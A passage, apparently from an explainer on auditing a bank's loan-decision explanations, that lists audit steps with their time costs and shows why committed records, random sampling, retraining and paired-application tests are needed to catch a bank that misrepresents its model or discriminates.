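| 3. The bank logs every explanation it sends, with the rank of each case and the nearest opposing examples. | Some programming at the start |
| 4. The auditor checks the pool against secret records from past applicants. | Months of collecting letters |
| 5. She retrains the model from the committed file and compares the result with the bank's model. | Seconds |
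| 6. She re-ranks the pool for every explanation, first by the stated distance and then by the alternatives. | Minutes per distance |
| 7. She draws 36 explanations at random and compares the facts in them with the original applications. | About a week, at an hour each |
| 8. If the bank cites influential training data, she deletes each training application in turn and retrains. | Under three hours |
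| 9. She submits pairs of applications that differ only in sex or another protected feature. | A few hundred queries |

The bank has to publish its commitments before it learns anything about the auditor's records or her random draw. Otherwise it could restore the few applicants she knows about and leave out the rest, or correct the 36 explanations she is about to check. A sample of 36 gives her a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 8% of explanations.

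Collecting the secret records is probably the step that takes the most work, because it depends on past applicants' cooperation. An auditor who can't collect them could instead compare the number of applicants in the pool with the figures in the bank's accounts. This might show that applicants are missing from the pool, but not which ones.

If the bank uses a large neural network, retraining could take days or weeks and may not reproduce the same model. The bank would then have to keep a copy of the model behind each explanation, and the auditor could test only a few cited examples by deleting them and retraining. If the bank refuses to let anyone see the model, a system like ExpProof could replace some of the checks, taking a minute or more per explanation. So far, such systems cover only feature lists from small models.

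The auditor still needs to submit pairs of applications at the end, because a bank can pass all the earlier checks with a model that discriminates. The bank could show every refused woman her true nearest neighbours, correctly ranked and described, and still refuse women it would have approved as men.
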